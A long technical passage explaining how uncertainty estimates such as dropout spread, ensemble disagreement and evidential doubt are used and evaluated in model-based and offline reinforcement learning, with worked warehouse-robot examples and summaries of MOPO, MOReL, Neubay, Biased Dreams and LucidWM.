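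Distance doesn't explain everything, since dropout and ensembles did badly even on random noise in Charpentier and colleagues' tests. The task also matters. PostNet was one of the two best methods in those tests, but it was among the worst when Hofman and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on far-OOD photographs. A deep ensemble clearly beat a single network in the ImageNet test. Rankings from small control tasks may therefore not hold for large image classifiers, or vice versa.

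More training data can improve or worsen detection. Ancell and colleagues trained BNNs on between 100 and 60,000 images, and both detection and accuracy improved as the number grew. More data can shrink the spread only on familiar inputs, as in the three-bump model. Li and colleagues had found the opposite for a classifier's last layer.

The same passes can give different results depending on how a researcher summarises them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* tested MC dropout on a classifier trained on ImageNet, with photographs of places as OOD inputs. Mutual information gave an AUROC of 0.81, the sum of the variances of the class probabilities gave 0.74, and a measure based on the top-ranked class gave 0.67. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) also found mutual information best for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For classifiers, the variance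 across passes is therefore probably not the best summary. These comparisons don't apply to a braking model, because it predicts a number and has no class probabilities.

Finally, researchers can tune a method on the same OOD data they later use to report its results. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's main tables give the best of five training runs. For ensembles on Cartpole, the best run scored 0.99 and the mean was 0.88. An engineer without OOD examples can't pick the best run this way and should expect a score closer to the mean.

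Choosing the dropout rate raises a similar problem. In a comparison in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), MC dropout with a rate of 0.1 had an AUROC of 0.85 on far-OOD images and an accuracy of 87%. A rate of 0.5 lowered the AUROC to 0.82 but raised the accuracy to 90%. Engineers usually choose the rate by accuracy, which here would have given them the worse detector. Choosing it by AUROC would have required OOD images. A fairer test tunes the method on one kind of OOD input and reports the result on another.

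## How does an agent use the standard deviation when it relies on a learned model?

An agent that plans with a learned dynamics model chooses the model's inputs by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, whereas an engineer can judge an image classifier's uncertainty warnings on a fixed set of test images. The agent's search tends to end at inputs where the model is wrong, so the agent needs a rule for acting on the standard deviation as well as a way to compute it.

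### How planning selects for errors

Suppose the warehouse robot's planner compares 200 plans by their predicted return, the total reward along each plan's rollout. Every plan would actually earn 10. The model's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the 190 plans that stay on concrete and 3 for the ten that cross the wet ramp. On average, the highest predicted return is 11.4 among the concrete plans and 14.6 among the ramp plans. The planner therefore picks a ramp plan about 98% of the time, although only one plan in twenty crosses the ramp and those plans are no better than the rest.

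Researchers call this model exploitation. In the example, the model's errors on the ramp average zero. The bias toward the ramp comes from taking the maximum, which favours plans whose errors happen to be large and positive.

The problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed dataset. An agent that can act during training will drive onto the ramp, record the real stopping distance and correct its model, but an offline agent has no way to do this. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for simulated walking robots inside a learned model with no safeguards. The policies often became about as good as those from established offline methods, but after a few hundred more rounds of training, several quickly got worse, which suggests that they had begun to exploit the model.

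### Averaging over sampled models

An agent can score each plan under several sampled networks and choose the plan with the highest average. If one of five networks predicts a return of 20 on the ramp and the other four predict 6, the average is 8.8, so the robot chooses a plan worth 10 on concrete instead. A robot using only the network that predicted 20 would have taken the ramp. But if that network had predicted 50, the average would have been 14.8, and the robot that averages all five would have taken the ramp too.

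PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011, averages over the uncertainty of a Gaussian process while improving a policy. Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen replaced the Gaussian process with a dropout network in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (2016). They used stochastic passes directly for control, drawing one set of weights for each simulated trajectory, and achieved a lower total cost than the original PILCO.

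PETS, a planning method by Chua, Calandra, McAllister and Levine (2018), uses an ensemble of separately trained networks instead. It simulates each candidate sequence of actions many times with different members of the ensemble and averages the rewards. The agent then carries out only the first action of the best sequence and plans again. On a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, PETS needed only an eighth as much data to match a leading method that learns without a dynamics model.

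Depeweg and colleagues use a BNN to train a policy. For each rollout, they pick a starting state from the data, draw one set of weights and simulate what the policy would do. They then adjust the policy by gradient descent to lower the average cost over the rollouts.

A plain average doesn't distinguish a certain return of 10 from an even chance of 0 or 20. Depeweg and colleagues therefore add a term for the risk that the model is wrong. For a policy that runs for T steps with cost c_t at step t, they define the model's bias as the sum of the gaps between the real expected cost and the predicted one. If the true dynamics are a random draw from the approximate posterior q, then

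expected bias ≤ SD_w(E[c₁ | w]) + … + SD_w(E[c_T | w])

where SD_w is the standard deviation across draws of the weights. This follows because the average distance of a quantity from its mean can't exceed its standard deviation. Each E[c_t | w] already averages over random outcomes, so a bumpy but well-studied floor adds little to the sum. The bound depends on the true dynamics being a typical draw from q. If q is too narrow, or all its networks share an error, the real bias can be much larger.

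### Subtracting a penalty

A planner can also subtract a multiple of the spread from each plan's mean return:

score = mean return − λ × spread

Suppose a concrete plan has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a ramp plan has a mean return of 12 and a standard deviation of 3. Their scores are equal when 10 − 0.5λ = 12 − 3λ, which gives λ = 0.8.

| λ | Concrete plan | Ramp plan | Choice |
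|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | ramp |
| 0.5 | 9.75 | 10.5 | ramp |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 | tie |
| 1 | 9.5 | 9 | concrete |

The right λ depends on the scale of the spread. If a different dropout rate doubled both spreads without changing the means, the choice would flip at λ = 0.4.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply the penalty at every step of a rollout. For a state s and action a, with predicted reward r(s, a) and an estimate u(s, a) of the model's error, the agent trains on

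r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The justification for the penalty starts from the difference between a policy's return in the model and its return in reality. If the model's rewards are correct, this difference comes entirely from wrong next states. Each wrong state contributes the difference in future reward between the state the model predicts and the state the agent would really reach. If u is never smaller than the model's error, and λ is large enough to convert that error into lost future reward, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real return. A policy that does well on the lower bound must do at least as well in reality, so the agent gains nothing by seeking out the model's mistakes.

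The theoretical value of λ can be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, the total future reward is at most 100. If u measures error in the probabilities of next states, λ is then 0.99 × 100 = 99. An error of 1% therefore subtracts 0.99 from the reward at each step, when the most the agent can receive is 1. Yu and colleagues tune λ instead of using its theoretical value.

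They also prove that the learned policy's real return is at least any other policy's real return minus 2λ times the total of u along that other policy's imagined trajectory. The model should be accurate on trajectories like those in the data, so the learned policy should do about as well as the policy that collected the data, or better. Like the lower bound, this result requires u to be at least as large as the true error, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate they use in practice is not guaranteed to be.

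### Which uncertainty MOPO uses

MOPO trains an ensemble in which each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the outcome, and it sets the estimate u to the largest of the predicted standard deviations, not to the disagreement between networks. In the earlier split, these standard deviations represent aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically ensemble disagreement, which does not match the original formula. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the formula correctly and notes that Lu and colleagues later tried ensemble-based measures in the same algorithm.

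The choice can change which plans the agent avoids. Suppose five networks predict stopping distances of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres on the ramp, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. MOPO's u is 0.1, while the standard deviation across the predictions is 1.43. On a well-studied but bumpy floor where all five predict 2 metres with a noise standard deviation of 0.9, u is 0.9 and the standard deviation across the predictions is zero. MOPO would then penalise the familiar floor nine times as heavily as the ramp. Yu and colleagues take the maximum over the ensemble to be cautious, which makes u large if even one network predicts a lot of noise on an unfamiliar input, but training doesn't ensure that any of them will.

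The penalty still helped in their tests on twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark of simulated robots where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The method that MOPO builds on averaged 23.5 without the penalty and 36.7 with it. The score rose on eleven datasets but fell from 56 to 24 on the twelfth, where imitating the recorded actions scored 112.

In another test, the data came from a half-cheetah trained to run, but the agent was now rewarded for running while jumping. The best trajectory in the data had a return of 1,809 under the new reward. The unpenalised method reached 2,971 and MOPO reached 4,017, so the penalty did not confine the agent to behaviour it had already seen.

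Later work on robots penalises disagreement directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025) adapts MOPO to PPO, a common algorithm for training policies, and penalises imagined steps with high epistemic uncertainty. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training*, reproduced this setup in simulation with an ensemble. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more uncertain states. As the penalty weight λ increased, the imagined reward fell closer to what the policy earned in the simulator. A smaller gap makes the imagined reward a more reliable estimate of the policy's performance, but doesn't mean that the policy performs better.

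### Halting at the edge of the data

MOReL stops a rollout instead of penalising it gradually. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks from different starting weights and, for each state and action, find the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the action takes the simulated agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a reward of −κ at every step. The largest distance is more sensitive to a single outlying prediction than the standard deviation. For example, if the predictions are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 2.0 metres, the largest distance is 1.2 metres and the standard deviation is 0.6 metres.

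The halt state discourages the planner from passing through unfamiliar states, even late in a rollout. With κ = 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, a risky route that earns 1 per step for 50 steps and then halts collects 39.5 before halting and loses 60.5 afterwards, a total of −21. The planner prefers a slow route through familiar states that earns 0.2 per step indefinitely, which is worth 20.

Kidambi and colleagues compared a policy's return in this pessimistic model with its return in the original simulator, which served as the real environment. The pessimistic return never substantially exceeded the real one during training, as their theory predicts. On the twelve D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO averaged 36.6. MOReL scored higher on all eight datasets with hopping and two-legged walking robots, while MOPO scored higher on all four with the half-cheetah. The methods also differ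 in how they measure uncertainty and train the policy, so the comparison doesn't show that halting is better than a penalty.

Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty has the advantage of letting an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. Suppose crossing a wet patch takes two steps, each with a penalty of 3, and going round it reduces the reward by 10. A planner with a penalty crosses the patch because the penalties total only 6, while a planner with a halt state has to go round.

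Neither rule can make up for missing data. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the best policy depends on states and actions that the dataset lacks, every offline method must do badly in some environments. When they replaced data from a partly trained robot with the same amount of data from random movements, MOReL's return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 for a hopping robot and from 3,663 to 1,001 for a four-legged one.

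The halting rule is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined trajectories in a similar way, but gives zero reward after the stop instead of a large negative one. This discourages the agent from entering unfamiliar states only if continuing would earn a positive reward. If every step gives a reward of −1, as in a task where the robot should finish quickly, the agent could avoid further negative rewards by entering unfamiliar states and ending the trajectory early.

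### Slowing down or asking for help

Rules for imagined trajectories affect which policy an agent learns, but when a real robot's predictions have a large spread, it has other options, such as driving more slowly. The faster robot's five passes on input B gave a mean stopping distance of 2.0 metres, with a total standard deviation of 0.892 metres. Suppose a shelf stands 2.5 metres ahead, and the planner requires the mean plus two standard deviations to fit within that distance. At the current speed, this sum is 3.78 metres. If both the distance and its standard deviation grow with the square of the speed, the robot has to slow down by 19%. On input A, which has the same mean, the sum is 2.20 metres, so the robot can keep its speed.

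Kahn and colleagues used a rule of this kind in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017). Their networks predicted the probability of a collision from camera images, and the team estimated uncertainty by combining dropout with networks trained on resampled data. A quadrotor and a small car moved cautiously in unfamiliar surroundings and faster where the predictions were more certain. In McAllister and colleagues' tests, the car instead called for help when confidence was low.

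In *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks*, Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019) let a robot ask for more training when it is unsure what to do. Their method uses stochastic passes through a single BNN, fitted with Bayes by Backprop. The BNN represents the policy, not the dynamics. It learns to imitate a demonstrator, and its spread shows how uncertain it is about which action the demonstrator would take. The robot acts as follows:

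1. Feed the BNN a short history of states, actions and rewards, from which it can infer hidden conditions such as the robot's mass.
2. Run several passes. Use the mean as the action, and average the standard deviations over the action's dimensions.
3. Smooth this average over recent steps and compare it with c × Ω, where Ω is the average uncertainty over the conditions the robot has already trained on.
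4. If it is higher, stop, collect demonstrations under the current conditions, retrain the BNN, update Ω and start again.

Ω starts at zero, so the robot always asks for demonstrations the first time.

Thakur and colleagues tested the link between spread and performance on a real pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. They trained the BNN with one weight on the pendulum and then tried other weights on it. Runs with a higher spread tended to earn less reward. They tested the requests for help on simulated robots whose body parts varied in length and mass, with previously trained agents as demonstrators. The robot performed almost as well as one that asked for demonstrations under every new condition, and it made fewer requests. Lowering c made it ask more often but hardly improved its performance.

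An engineer can also work out in advance where a policy may need supervision. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) computes a lower bound on the probability that a policy reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. The method divides the state space into cells, gives the goal cells a success probability of 1 and works backward one step at a time. For each cell, it finds sets of weights that take every point in the cell to cells with a known bound. If weights with 95% of the posterior probability lead to cells with a bound of 0.9, the new bound is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, or slightly less after allowing for noise.

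They computed such bounds for control problems with up to 25 dimensions, and could adjust policies to raise the bounds. A bound of 0.855 applies to trajectories that the trained BNN predicts, not to those in the real warehouse. If the BNN's predictions about the ramp are wrong but have a small standard deviation, the bound will be wrong too. The calculation also averages over the posterior again at every step, which can understate the effect of an error that repeats, as using new dropout masks at every step can.

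### Seeking disagreement

If an agent can collect new data safely, a large spread is a reason to visit a state. The rule is the penalty with its sign reversed. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, add a bonus to the reward:

total reward = task reward + w × disagreement

Five small networks, trained alongside the world model, each predict a compressed version of the next observation. The agent earns a bonus for their disagreement, measured as the variance of the five predictions, and this bonus shrinks as an area becomes familiar. A reward for prediction error would not always shrink, because an agent could keep earning it by watching random noise on a television screen. Networks trained on the same noise should come to agree on its average, so the disagreement bonus should still shrink.

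Seeking out unfamiliar states increases the risk of learning from hallucinated rollouts, so Liu and colleagues also use disagreement as a filter. Because disagreement normally grows with the length of a rollout, they keep a running mean and standard deviation of it for each step, and flag any state whose disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the mean for its step. The agent doesn't train on a rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. For example, it could still train on a 16-step rollout with three flagged states, so a rollout can briefly enter unfamiliar states without being excluded.

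After 100,000 training steps in a driving simulator, the full method had an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, the world-model agent it builds on. Its cars drove farther (502 metres compared with 391) but scored worse on crash intensity (3,064 compared with 2,449). The bonus and the filter each improved the reward alone, and they worked best together. A filter with one average for all steps did worse than the step-by-step version. The method also had the highest score on four of five Atari games, though Liu and colleagues had chosen games on which DreamerV3 struggled.

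The filter compares each rollout with other recent ones, not with a fixed standard. If most rollouts begin to hallucinate in the same period, they raise the running mean, and the filter may let them through.

### Choosing how far to imagine

Zymla and colleagues use disagreement earlier, while training the world model itself. They train it on long forecasts, feeding its own predictions back as inputs. Early in training these forecasts quickly become inaccurate, so a fixed length of 32 steps wastes computation on predictions that contribute little to training. Their method stops each rollout when the model's uncertainty reaches a threshold and computes the training loss only on the steps completed by then.

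They compared two ways to estimate uncertainty. The first used an ensemble of five output heads and took the variance of their mean predictions. The heads shared a recurrent network, so they were less independent than five separate networks would be. The second used MC dropout and took the variance across 10 stochastic forward passes through one network, which they enlarged to match the capacity of the five heads.

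To set the threshold, they first trained the model for 50 iterations on single-step predictions and then for ten more on full 32-step rollouts. During the last ten, they recorded the uncertainty two steps into the forecast. They took the median and averaged it over at least three training runs, which gave 0.081 for the ensemble. After that, every rollout ran for at least four steps and ended at the first step where the average uncertainty reached this value. Thresholds taken from later steps of the forecast, up to 0.133, allowed longer rollouts earlier in training but did not improve accuracy.

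The main tests used about six million recorded transitions from a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-D. In the units of the table, always predicting the average state gives an error of about 1. For the adaptive and 8-step schemes, the last column gives the steps needed to match the accuracy of fixed 32-step training:

| Training scheme, with ensemble | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps in training |
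|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps after warm-up | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| Always 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| The 2025 robotic world model, reimplemented | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Stop when uncertainty is high | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive scheme needed 72% fewer rollout steps than the fixed 32-step scheme. It also had the lowest error over 160 steps, although constant 8-step training was slightly more accurate over 32 steps. Stopping by uncertainty also performed better in a test on a second simulated robot.

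MC dropout worked less well than the ensemble. Zymla and colleagues tried dropout rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, and adaptive truncation was clearly active only at 0.8. At the two lower rates, the rollouts stayed at the four-step minimum throughout training, so the model was never trained on long forecasts and its errors on them grew sharply. Even at 0.8, adaptive truncation improved only marginally on fixed 32-step training with dropout, and the ensemble was more accurate for the same computation.

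Rollouts could lengthen only if uncertainty at step four fell below the level measured at step two during warm-up. The ensemble's disagreement fell far enough as the model learned, but the variance from dropout at the lower rates did not. This fits the earlier finding that dropout's spread need not shrink as evidence accumulates. However, Zymla and colleagues tested dropout with only the strictest kind of threshold, and a looser one might have let the rollouts lengthen.

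Zymla and colleagues also recorded the ensemble's rollout lengths and replayed them in new training runs without using uncertainty. The resulting models were equally accurate, within the variation between runs. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them, and disagreement was useful because it provided a good schedule without tuning. They did not compare this schedule with a handwritten one that gradually lengthened the rollouts. In their later policy training, models trained with adaptive rollouts had no clear advantage over those trained with fixed ones.

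### Adapting instead of avoiding

Penalties and halt states steer an agent away from what it doesn't know. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Conservatism*, argue that this is a poor rule when the data contains few good actions. Their example is a two-armed slot machine. The data shows that arm 0 pays out half the time and includes no pulls of arm 1. In their experiment, an ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times as high for arm 1 as for arm 0, so a large enough penalty stops the agent from ever trying arm 1.

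Suppose instead that the agent pulls arm 1 for the first five of 100 rounds, then plays the better arm for the remaining 95. If arm 1 pays out 99% of the time, the agent wins about 99 times, compared with 50 for the cautious agent. If arm 1 pays out 1% of the time, the agent wins about 2.5 fewer times than the cautious agent.

Neubay trains an agent on imagined rollouts, using an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks as a sample of plausible worlds. Each rollout takes place in one of these worlds, and the agent isn't told which. The agent maximises its average return over all the worlds, whereas a cautious agent would prepare for the worst plausible one. Because it has a memory, the Neubay agent can learn to test what kind of world it is in and adjust its behaviour.

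Neubay still uses disagreement to end rollouts, stopping one when the standard deviation of the networks' mean predictions exceeds its highest value in the dataset. This limit is loose, and rollouts often run for hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit to the 90th percentile of the dataset's values, the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

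The agent values an action by adding up the imagined rewards along a rollout, then adding its own estimate of the rewards that would follow. Such estimates tend to be too high, especially without a penalty to lower them. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the final estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps but only 0.13 after 200, so the agent depends less on it when rollouts are longer. Ni and colleagues saw severe overestimation in the runs with short rollouts.

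They also tested what happens when a penalty for disagreement is added to Neubay. They scaled it so that λ = 1 subtracts 1 from the reward at the dataset's average uncertainty. The maze column covers the four mazes on which the agent scored above zero:

| λ | Walking and running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 12.0 |

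A small penalty barely changed the average score for walking and running, but even the smallest one ruined performance in the mazes. Removing the agent's memory also did far more harm in the mazes, where the score fell to 1.3, than in walking and running, where it fell only to 75.8. This is probably because an agent has to remember where it has been to work out a maze's layout.

The best cautious method scored higher than Neubay on average in all four groups of tasks, by 83.6 to 80.1 on walking and running and by 64.9 to 28.8 in the mazes, although Neubay had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets. Neubay was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor data, but on only 3 of 15 that covered a narrow range of fairly good behaviour. Ni and colleagues attribute the weaker results to large model errors outside that range. On one such dataset, from a hopping robot, adding a penalty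 raised Neubay's score from 54.2 to 105.8.

The slot-machine agent can experiment because choosing a bad arm means missing only a few wins, but a robot that tests an unknown ramp at full speed may crash and not get a second attempt. Averaging over the sampled networks will make the robot cautious only if some of them predict the crash and the reward function penalizes a crash heavily enough.

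## Why can the standard deviation fall while an imagined trajectory goes wrong?

Penalties and stopping rules use the standard deviation at each step of a rollout, so they help only if it is large where the trajectory goes wrong. But the standard deviation at step 20 measures only how much the networks' predictions differ given the imagined state at step 19. If that state is already wrong, the networks may still all make the same prediction.

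### A small spread on a wrong path

Suppose the warehouse robot is stuck against a shelf, 40 centimetres from the middle of the aisle. In all its training data it steered back to the middle whenever it strayed. Five learned models therefore predict that each step will shrink the offset, to 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 or 0.6 times its current value. The planner feeds their average prediction back in as the next state, while the real robot stays where it is:

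| Step | Imagined offset (cm) | Spread at this step (cm) | Real error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3.2 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.6 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 | 35 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 37.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 38.75 |

The spread halves at every step while the error grows. At step 5 the models start from an imagined robot position 2.5 centimetres from the middle. That position is familiar, and their predictions would be right for a robot that was actually there.

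Giving each network its own rollout, as with fixed dropout masks, helps little here. The standard deviation of the five imagined offsets would still fall, from 3.2 centimetres after one step to 1.1 centimetres after five, because every network moves the state toward the same familiar place. On the slippery ramp, by contrast, repeated errors added up over 100 steps.

### Compressing images into a latent state

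A latent dynamics model compresses what an agent has seen into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list will change. Agents that work from camera images seldom plan by predicting the images themselves, because even a 64 by 64 image has 4,096 pixels, and most have no bearing on what the agent should do.

A widely used design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which the Dreamer family of agents uses. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe its four parts:

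- an encoder, which updates the latent state when a new image arrives
- a transition network, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, without the new image
- a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image
- a reward network, which predicts the reward in a latent state

Training improves the reconstructed images and predicted rewards. It also reduces the KL divergence between the encoder's latent state and the one the transition network predicts without the image. During an imagined rollout, the transition network receives no new images, so nothing corrects the latent state if it drifts.

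### Drifting back to familiar states

Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement signals such drift in four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop, and making a two-legged robot run. For each task, they trained five agents from different random seeds for a million steps each. They did this with two versions of the RSSM, one with continuous latent states and one with categorical ones, and the results were similar.

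To measure epistemic uncertainty, they trained an ensemble of five more networks to predict the latent state one step ahead. They used the ensemble's disagreement only to judge each step, not to produce the rollouts. For every trained agent, they collected 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starts. From the states in these rollouts, they picked the ten with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar starts. They then ran ten new 50-step rollouts from each.

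Berger and colleagues added a second decoder that converts latent states into body positions, because a latent state can't be compared directly with a robot's real posture. They ran the imagined actions in the simulator and measured the average distance between predicted and real positions.

This error grew along the imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the error kept growing. In two-dimensional plots, the rollouts from unfamiliar starts moved toward the paths that the latent state usually followed, which Berger and colleagues call attractor behaviour.

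The added decoder probably didn't cause the error, because when the model received a new image at every step, the decoded positions stayed accurate from familiar starts and became more accurate from unfamiliar ones. How the team chose the unfamiliar starts may explain part of the initial fall in disagreement, since lower values usually follow extremely high ones. That can't explain why disagreement stayed low as the error grew, which also happened from familiar starts.

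Predicted rewards along imagined rollouts were systematically higher than the rewards the same actions earned in the simulator. When the model received a new image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. A trained agent collects much of its data while performing well, so the familiar states that rollouts drift toward often have high rewards. Unlike in model exploitation, these overestimates arise before any planner searches for them.

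### How far the finding reaches

For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that predicts a simulated cheetah's physical state directly, from joint positions and similar measurements. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable and disagreement among its members remained high, so a planner can detect that kind of failure. However, the comparison rests on plots of selected rollouts, and the two cheetahs came from different simulated environments. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor as an observation, not a definitive finding.

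They suspect the cause is how these models learn to compress images. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone would not fix the problem. They have not tested this explanation or worked out the mechanism mathematically, and their experiments cover only RSSMs.

They also tested ensembles, not stochastic passes through one network. MC dropout would probably have the same problem, because its passes would also start from the imagined latent state. The networks it samples share most of their trained weights, so they are likely to share the pull toward familiar states.

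An agent rule that ends a rollout at its first doubtful step would still catch the unfamiliar starts, where disagreement was high. A rule that requires several doubtful steps, such as Liu and colleagues' filter, could miss them. Neither rule would catch the errors that built up from familiar starts.

### Multiplying trust along the rollout

An agent can carry early doubt forward by giving each imagined step a trust value between 0 and 1 and multiplying these values along the rollout. If every step has a trust of 0.95, the product after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

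Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, build this into LucidWM, which estimates the doubt about each step from a single pass. It applies to latent states made up of categorical variables, each of which takes one of K classes. Where an ordinary transition network applies softmax to its raw class scores, LucidWM converts each score into a non-negative number eᵢ, the evidence for class i. If S is the total evidence and W a fixed prior weight, then

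doubt u = W / (W + S)

probability of class i = (1 − u) × eᵢ/S + u/K

Suppose three classes have evidence 6, 2 and 0, and W is 2. The total evidence is 8, the doubt is 0.2 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. With no evidence, the doubt would be 1 and each class would have a probability of one third. With two classes and W = 2, these formulas describe the coin of unknown bias. Its doubt is 1 before the first toss and 0.002 after a thousand.

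The trust in a step is 1 minus its doubt, averaged over the variables and rescaled so that the smallest doubt the model allows, 0.01, gives a trust of 1. Wen and colleagues give the example of an eight-step rollout with a doubt of 0.40 at steps 3 and 4 and 0.01 elsewhere. The doubt returns to 0.01 at step 5, but the product of the trusts so far stays at 0.37 until the end. When the agent learns from this rollout, it relies less on the imagined rewards after the doubtful steps and more on its general estimate of each state's value. The weight of the full eight-step return falls from 0.70 to 0.26.

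Another option was to carry the uncertainty forward through the imagined state itself. In a trained model, typically less than 1% of the earlier uncertainty survived each step, so an uncertain step added almost nothing to the uncertainty of later steps.

Multiplying the trust values can flag a bad rollout only if some step has more than the minimum doubt. Otherwise the product stays at 1 however long the rollout is, so the errors that grew from familiar starts in *Biased Dreams* could still go unnoticed. The product of 0.36 would be the probability that a 20-step rollout is correct only if each trust value were the probability that its step is right, given that all the earlier ones were.

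### Can a network learn how much evidence it has?

Training data contains correct outcomes but no correct values for the amount of evidence, so the total S depends on the training objective. This is a general problem for evidential methods, in which a network outputs a distribution over probabilities to represent its epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that common objectives for such networks do not lead them to represent this uncertainty faithfully.

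The paper's main example is a learner that outputs a distribution over a coin's possible biases. The learner's loss is the average squared error over that distribution. As with dropout masks, this average includes the variance, so the loss is lowest when the variance is zero. The learner is therefore as certain that the coin is fair after five heads in ten tosses as it is after 500 in 1,000.

The usual remedy is a penalty for certainty, but then the result depends on the penalty's weight. Bengs and colleagues simulated this for up to 100,000 coin tosses. With a weight of 0.00001, the learner was completely certain after ten tosses. After 100,000 tosses of a fair coin, judging by the entropies they report, a weight of 10 gave a distribution about ten times as wide as a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 0.5, the distribution was about as wide for a coin that lands heads 5% of the time as for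 a fair coin, whereas an exact posterior would be less than half as wide. Their theorems rule out penalties that are too small or too large. A range in between may work, but an engineer has no true value of epistemic uncertainty to tune the weight against.

LucidWM avoids the first problem because its main loss depends only on the final class probabilities, not on an average over a distribution. That loss therefore does not determine the total amount of evidence, since totals of 8, 18 and 198 can all produce the probabilities 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Wen and colleagues add a penalty on evidence, which selects the smallest total that gives the same probabilities. In their analysis of an idealised case, where each combination of state and action has its own evidence, the doubt is never lower than the number of observed transitions justifies. For the example with eight observations, one setting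 of the penalty gives a doubt of 0.24 instead of 0.20. A combination that the agent has never tried has a doubt of 1.

The same proof implies that the doubt settles at K times the probability of the least likely class, which for a fair coin is 2 × 0.5 = 1 even after a million tosses. In this extreme case, LucidWM's doubt doesn't distinguish a well-studied random outcome from an unknown one. The problem should be milder with the 32 classes per variable that most of the tested models use, because real outcomes rarely spread evenly over all of them. A real network also shares its weights between situations, so evidence from familiar situations may carry over to unfamiliar ones, and only tests can show how often that happens.

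### Testing the doubt

Wen and colleagues added LucidWM to four existing world models and compared its doubt with seventeen other measures of uncertainty, eleven in each of two tests. In the test most relevant to rollouts, they started from real states and replaced the agent's actions with random ones. They then divided each measure's value under random actions by its value under the original actions, so 1 means no response. These are the ratios for a simulated walking robot:

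| World model | LucidWM's doubt | Entropy | Five-network ensemble | MC dropout, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| R2-Dreamer | 3.11 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| EMERALD | 3.13 | 1.55 | 1.53 | 0.05 |
| OC-STORM | 5.62 | 2.74 | 4.18 | 4.37 |

The last column gives direct evidence about stochastic passes. The variance from MC dropout rose in eight of the sixteen combinations of world model and task, fell in seven and did not change in one. In EMERALD, it dropped to a twentieth of its normal value just as the walking robot's actions became nonsense. Wen and colleagues applied the masks only to the part of the network that outputs the transition, so dropout throughout the network might behave differently. LucidWM's doubt measure had the highest ratio in every combination.

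For the same increase, these ratios are higher for measures that start near zero. If a measure rises from 1 to 3, adding 1 to all its values would reduce the ratio from 3 to 2, but the measure would separate the same inputs just as well.

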